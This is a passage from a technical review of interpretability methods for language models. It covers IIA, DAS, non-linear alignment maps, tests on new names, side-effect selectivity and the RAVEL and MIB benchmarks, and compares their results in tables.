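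The experiments also included four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task with Mary and John. The hypothesized algorithm stores which of the two names is repeated. For randomly initialized models of every size, the RevNet reached a near-perfect IIA in the middle layer. These models cannot do the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth condition, and the theorem does not cover this result. A high IIA is still possible because IIA only counts runs with a swap. The map can supply the right answer after a swap even if the network would get the sentence wrong without one.

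Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA before, at and after that point. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed Pythia's accuracy and was near perfect only once Pythia was fully trained. Maps with one or two layers fell in between, reaching perfect alignment as training went on.

These maps could swap half of the network's dimensions and were trained on a million interventions, compared with one dimension and 400 pairs for DAS in *CausalGym*. They were still difficult to train. IIA often stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped, and for one of five further training runs of Pythia-410M, no good map emerged even though the network had learned the task.

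### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If researchers allow any map, every algorithm fits and a high IIA means nothing. If they allow only linear maps, the result depends on an assumption about how networks represent information, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Between these extremes, they must trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, and no principle determines how much complexity to allow.

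They point out that researchers had the same kind of dispute over how complex a probe may be, and never settled it. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what a network uses instead of what a classifier can extract, but the theorem shows that the problem returns when the map is sufficiently flexible. They list Hewitt and Liang's control tasks among the proposed remedies, and note that Arora and colleagues have already applied these to causal abstraction.

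Applying that control to an unrestricted map would reveal a problem with the method. The lookup table can send (2, 1) to an activation that produces "dog" as easily as to one that produces "are", so IIA would be perfect for both sets of answers and selectivity would be zero. But selectivity would be zero for every network and every algorithm, including the correct one, so the control wouldn't help anyone choose between hypotheses.

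### Testing the map on new names

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In one of their experiments, the RevNet's IIA stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step. On the training data itself, IIA exceeded 99% with 1,000 examples but stayed below 55% with 1,280,000. The RevNet was apparently too small for the lookup table it needed.

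If a map is a lookup table, it should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with different names for training and testing. The RevNet no longer found an alignment on the random network, but it still found a perfect one on the trained network, where the linear map also still did reasonably well.

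Testing a map on new names is the best reply to the theorem so far. A random network turns each name into an arbitrary vector, so the map has to learn what to do with every name separately. A trained network has to handle names it has rarely seen in such sentences, and representing the order of the names independently of which names they are helps it do so. The test measures whether the map can rely on such a representation. Testing a probe on words absent from its training data works for the same reason.

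Generalization is not a sufficient test, though. In the perceptron experiments, the objects are random vectors, so practically every test input was new, and the RevNet still reached over 80% on a random network. It also generalized when it fitted the wrong algorithm to a network trained on another one. The dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP likewise worked on new names and templates. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorized particular cases, but not one that has learned its own general rule or that sends real information through an unused pathway.

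### Defending linear maps

Another reply is to defend the linear restriction on the map, on the grounds that it reflects what the rest of the network can do. Apart from some rescaling, a transformer's attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can read a linearly represented property in a single step. A property that only a deep RevNet can extract would be of little use to the next layer.

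*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. The known cases of non-linear representation come from smaller networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A GPT model trained on games of Othello seemed to be another case, but later work disputes this. These findings give some support to the view that large language models represent causal variables linearly. The support is weaker than it seems, because most researchers search with linear methods and would not notice a non-linear variable.

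Sutter and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps followed Pythia's accuracy during training and non-linear ones did not, but they write that they cannot justify the inference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes have a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Requiring linear maps rules out the lookup table in the proof but not dormant pathways, since every direction that Makelov and colleagues found was linear.

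### Several algorithms in one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sufficiently restricted method leaves only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example, "p or q, but not both" uses different intermediate values from "p without q, or q without p".

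Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and tried every assignment of their intermediate values to groups of neurons. After discarding assignments that were just narrower versions of others, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting instead from the network, they removed parts of it and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. These subnetworks had an average of 536 logic-gate interpretations each.

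These totals exaggerate the disagreement. If two neurons both carry "p or q", an algorithm can be assigned to either, and both assignments may be correct. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are more troubling. They were obtained without a trained map such as a rotation or RevNet, so a control for the flexibility of training would not remove them.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle. A language model performs many tasks at once, so the toy results may overstate its ambiguity. But it also has far more neurons, and nobody can enumerate its explanations to check.

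Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always matter, because several explanations can be equally good for predicting and controlling a network. In their reading of the dispute over dormant pathways, DAS still provides control when it uses an unusual route, which is enough for Wu and colleagues but not for Makelov and colleagues, who want to know how the network works when nobody intervenes. That reading seems right, but it means the pragmatic answer only helps someone who wants to steer a model and can accept any direction that works reliably. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model already computes a certain variable.

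Work from 2026 addresses the problem of non-uniqueness but does not eliminate it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that the alignment map between a network and an algorithm is not unique, and restricts its definition of a representation to linear maps of bounded size. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates two claims that are easy to conflate when IIA is high. Agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. That also requires an alignment that assigns each variable its own block of the network, with no overlap. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that even this is not enough if the map that creates the blocks is unrestricted, because their lookup table also gives each variable a separate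 coordinate.

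## Side effects, which control tasks do not measure

A swap that turns "is" into "are" might also change the verb's tense, and a control task would not detect this. The relevant measure is side-effect selectivity. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call it "selectivity" in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* and distinguish it from Hewitt and Liang's measure in a footnote.

An intervention can do well on a control task and badly on a test for side effects. Replacing the whole activation had high selectivity in *CausalGym*, but it transfers every other property of the source along with the target property. If a researcher replaces the activation at "Paris" with the one at "Tokyo" to change the continent, the network may also start to complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese".

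The opposite can happen in the invented network in which h₁ carries grammatical number and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a fourth entry, h₄, stores tense. A swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) changes the verb's number but does not change h₄, so its side-effect selectivity for tense is perfect. However, the swap works through a pathway the network never uses, and a method that can search for such pathways could also score well when the answers are arbitrary.

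### Judging an edit with a second probe

Canby and colleagues measured side effects in BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb masked. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") was supposed to stay the same. They edited the activation at the masked verb and passed the result to two validation probes, one for each property. They trained these probes on different sentences from those used to train the probes that guided the edits. They also balanced their training data so that the two properties were independent, which prevents a probe from using one noun's number to predict the other's.

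Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the target after the edit, P* the ideal probabilities, and k the number of possible values. Let Q and Q′ be the probabilities for the other property before and after the edit. Then

- completeness C = 1 − δ(P, P*) if the edit replaces one value with another;
- completeness C = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P, P*) if the edit removes the property, where P* gives every value the same probability;
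- side-effect selectivity S = 1 − δ(Q, Q′)/m;
- reliability = 2CS/(C + S), the harmonic mean of the two.

The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance from Q.

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so side-effect selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and side-effect selectivity, is about 0.74. An edit that did nothing would have perfect side-effect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability would be close to zero.

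The study compared three families of methods. Gradient-based edits train an MLP probe and then adjust the activation until that probe predicts the new value, within a limit on how far each entry may move. INLP (the method used in amnesic probing) and RLACE remove the property. RLACE looks for a small subspace whose deletion leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the property. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

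| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Side-effect selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

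The gradient-based edits change the target thoroughly but damage the other property, while the removal methods change the target less thoroughly and do less damage. Making any method stronger eventually lowered its side-effect selectivity. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three.

### Probes as judges

A validation probe measures what a classifier can decode from the edited activation, which may differ from what BERT uses, as it did for the least-squares probe in the birth-year experiment. Evaluating the edit with a separate probe makes the test less circular, but both probes learn the same property from the same kind of activations, and gradient-based edits come from a family of techniques designed to fool classifiers.

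Canby and colleagues therefore also checked BERT's choice of verb, which is correct 98.6% of the time without an edit. More reliable edits generally reduced this accuracy more, and AlterRep reduced it the most consistently. This is the best evidence that the validation probes track information BERT uses, although it covers only the last layer and one grammatical task.

The low completeness of the removal methods is less convincing. Suppose a removal method deletes every trace of the subject's number, and the validation probe then predicts "singular" with probability 0.9 for every sentence. The probe's output carries no information about the number, yet completeness is only 0.2, because it reaches 1 only if the probe predicts an even split on each sentence. There is no particular reason to expect an even split on activations unlike any the probe was trained on. Canby and colleagues mention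 this mismatch between the edited activations and the training data as a possible explanation for the low scores, but attribute the mismatch to the idea of removal itself, since no English sentence has a subject without number. Under either explanation, the scores do not show that INLP and RLACE leave two thirds of the information in place.

The main results use MLP validation probes, but their flexibility is a minor worry because linear probes ranked the methods in the same order in every layer. A more serious limit is that the study checks only one property besides the one being edited, so an edit that ruined the verb's tense would not lower a method's score.

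### Changing a city's continent but not its language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measured side effects through the network's own answers, so no probe has to act as judge. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. To test a subspace for the continent, they take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source and swap that subspace at the last token of the city's name. Llama-2-7B should now answer "Asia" when the prompt is about the continent of Paris, but still answer "French" when it is about the language. Three scores summarize the results:

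- Cause is the share of swaps after which the answer about the target attribute becomes the source's.
- Iso is the share of swaps after which answers about the other attributes remain the base's.
- Disentangle is the plain average of Cause and Iso.

The methods include DAS and a linear probe called RLAP. RLAP uses the RLACE algorithm to find a subspace, but swaps it instead of deleting it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) re-express activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Differential binary masking (DBM) trains a mask that selects individual neurons to swap. DBM and DAS both train on the network's answers after a swap. Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task versions of these two, MDBM and MDAS, which add a training objective to leave the other attributes unchanged.

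Half of the table covers entities absent from training, and the other half covers known entities in new prompts. The Cause and Iso columns give the published results, in percent, averaged over the five kinds of entity.

| Method | New entities: Cause | Iso | Disentangle | New prompts: Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | | | 40.5 | | | 39.5 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
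| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe (RLAP) | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

As a baseline, an intervention that did nothing would have a Cause score near zero and an Iso score equal to Llama's accuracy on the prompts, about 95%, so its Disentangle score would be about 48. PCA and the whole activation score lower than that, and on new entities the SAE and the linear probe do about as well as no intervention.

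The plain average also overstates the performance of methods that rarely change any attribute. For new verbs, MDAS changes the target attribute only 8.8% of the time and leaves the others intact 90.2% of the time, so its average is 49.5. If we apply the harmonic mean from the BERT study to the averages in the table, DAS beats MDAS on new entities by 55 to 47, but MDAS still leads on new prompts by 61 to 57.

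MDAS ranks first on the published score partly because it trains on both things the score measures. DAS had a similar advantage in *CausalGym* from training on the network's output, and MDAS also trains on side effects. *RAVEL* has no control task that could show how much this training contributes to either result.

A low Iso score does not always indicate a flaw in the method. A swap that moves Paris to Japan should also change its continent, because the country determines the continent. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, despite their different training objectives. This suggests that these attributes are close together in the network.

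*RAVEL* also shows that decoding accuracy can reveal little about an intervention's effect. In new prompts about entities seen in training, linear probes identified almost every attribute with 99 to 100% accuracy, including the year a laureate won the prize. For laureates not seen in training, accuracy on the award year was 8%. The probes had presumably memorized a year for each person, and a control task with a random label for each entity would probably have exposed this. Swapping the award-year subspace found by the probe changed Llama's answer in only 0.4% of cases with laureates seen in training, compared with 18.4% for the subspace found by DAS.

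### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes *RAVEL* in a larger benchmark for interpretability methods. One of the benchmark's two tracks concerns causal variables. A researcher proposes an algorithm for a task, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and submits the part of the activations that is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. For most tasks the score is IIA.

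The way Mueller and colleagues construct their pairs makes some side effects count against a method. Their algorithm for multiple-choice questions finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives an example in which the base labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source labels them K, B, Q and D, with the right answer in fourth place. Swapping only the position should produce "A", the base's fourth label, while swapping the letter should produce "D". A swap meant to change only the position therefore fails if it also transfers the letter.

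The baselines are DAS, the whole activation, and DBM applied to neurons, principal components or SAE features. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers. The last row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, which added random subspaces of the same size as those used for DAS.

| Method | Position, multiple choice | Position, science questions | Carry in addition | Continent (*RAVEL*) | Country (*RAVEL*) |
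|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 74 | 54 | 75 | 58 |
| DBM, neurons | 66 | 69 | 47 | 68 | 53 |
| DBM, principal components | 53 | 72 | 37 | 62 | 48 |
| DBM, SAE features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 64 | 50 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 | 53 | 47 |
| Random subspace | 33 | 33 | 26 | | |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS consistently does best, which they find unsurprising given its supervision. Exceptions include the carry variable in Gemma-2-2B, where every method is close to chance. The margins are also smaller than they look. Half of the *RAVEL* prompts are about an attribute that should not change, so doing nothing would score about 50, and DAS reaches only 58 for countries. DAS is also allowed to use many directions in this benchmark, rather than just one. It may use an eighth of the dimensions in the residual stream for *RAVEL* and half for the answer letter.

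The causal-variable track has no control task among its baselines. The other track, which scores methods for finding the components behind a behavior, uses random circuits as a sanity check. The random subspaces later added to the causal-variable track set a floor for its scores but, like the random rotation in the Alpaca experiment, do not test how flexible DAS is. The track also lacks a linear probe and the difference in means, the two methods that overtook DAS in *CausalGym* once Arora and colleagues subtracted the control.

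A public competition on the benchmark soon made the missing control more urgent. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised Llama's average from 75 to as much as 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries. They warn that such methods may locate features the model does not have, and write that "more controls are needed". A version of the control with "dog" and "give" would be easy to add, since the pairs and training code already exist.

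### Criticisms of IIA in 2026

IIA is still the working standard, and new methods are still measured against DAS. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, propose a way to find where a variable is stored that takes less compute, by comparing how swaps at different places change the output. They judge it by comparing its IIA with that of DAS on the benchmark's multiple-choice task. Without training a subspace, their method came within 3.5 points of DAS, and using it to choose where to run DAS made the search about 20 times faster. They add that a high IIA on the tested pairs does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

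Part of the reason is that IIA compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that the score uses only the answers the hypothesized algorithm predicts after a swap, not its variables or the steps between them. Any two algorithms that predict the same answers after the tested swaps therefore receive the same score.

Those predicted answers can also be the wrong target. In an experiment with Gemma-2-2B on science questions, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* trained one subspace to transfer the correct answers and another to transfer the network's own distribution over the four options. On 111 test pairs in which Gemma answered the source question wrongly, swapping along the second subspace reproduced Gemma's wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the first. The benchmark's score, which is computed only on questions the network gets right, was slightly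 higher for the first subspace (71.5 to 70.0). Filtering out mistakes thus hides a difference that matters to anyone who wants to know what the network represents, not just which answer is correct.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues that averaging results into a single IIA score also hides which inputs an explanation fails on. An IIA of 90% could mean that errors are scattered, or that the algorithm is right for nine kinds of prompt and wrong for a tenth kind. The paper instead looks for subsets of inputs within which every swap gives the predicted result, so that researchers can see where a hypothesis needs revision.

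*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such metrics. They built ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, deliberately broke either the system or the explanation, and checked whether more than thirty metrics distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. Only causal metrics did so reliably, and only if they also included interventions on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. An explanation that locates grammatical number in one subspace implies that the rest of the activation is irrelevant to number, but IIA does not test this.

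*RAVEL* tests for side effects by checking whether the chosen subspace influences anything besides its target. A complementary test, from Méloux and colleagues, checks whether the parts left out of the explanation also influence the target. Dormant pathways complicate this second test, because intervening on h₂ in the invented network would also change the verb. Whether the correct explanation passes then depends on which values the researcher considers fair to try.

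### Probing and DAS under different tests

The order of linear probes and DAS changes with the measure.

| Measure | Test | Which method is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | *CausalGym*, nine Pythia models | DAS in all nine |
| Raw effect (Cause) | *RAVEL*, Llama-2-7B | DAS, by 9 points on new entities and 18 on new prompts |
| Score minus control score | *CausalGym*, nine Pythia models | The probe in six of nine |
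| Side effects (Iso) | *RAVEL*, Llama-2-7B | DAS by 6 points on new entities, the probe by 5 on new prompts |
| Cause and Iso combined | *RAVEL*, Llama-2-7B | DAS, by 8 points on new entities and 6 on new prompts |
| Decoding accuracy | Birth years, Llama-2-7B | The probes |

DAS has a larger raw effect than the probe in both benchmarks. On new prompts, it changes the target far more often than the probe does but leaves the other attributes intact somewhat less often, as is usual for a stronger intervention. On new entities, it both changes the target and leaves the other attributes intact more often than the probe does. These results only partly support the suspicion that DAS gains its effect by disturbing everything else.

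*RAVEL* reports held-out decoding accuracy only for linear classifiers, so there is no direct comparison on that measure. The closest substitute is the experiment on birth years, but its decoding errors for DAS do not come from unseen names.

These rows cannot be combined into one ranking. The probe in *CausalGym* gives a single direction, and its penalty was tuned on the effect of its swaps, while the probe in *RAVEL* gives a subspace of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, whose size was tuned on the combined score. The tasks range from grammatical agreement to facts about cities, and the *RAVEL* results come from single runs on one model. Canby and colleagues did not test DAS, and *MIB* has no probe, so *RAVEL* is the only one of these benchmarks that compares probes with DAS on side effects.
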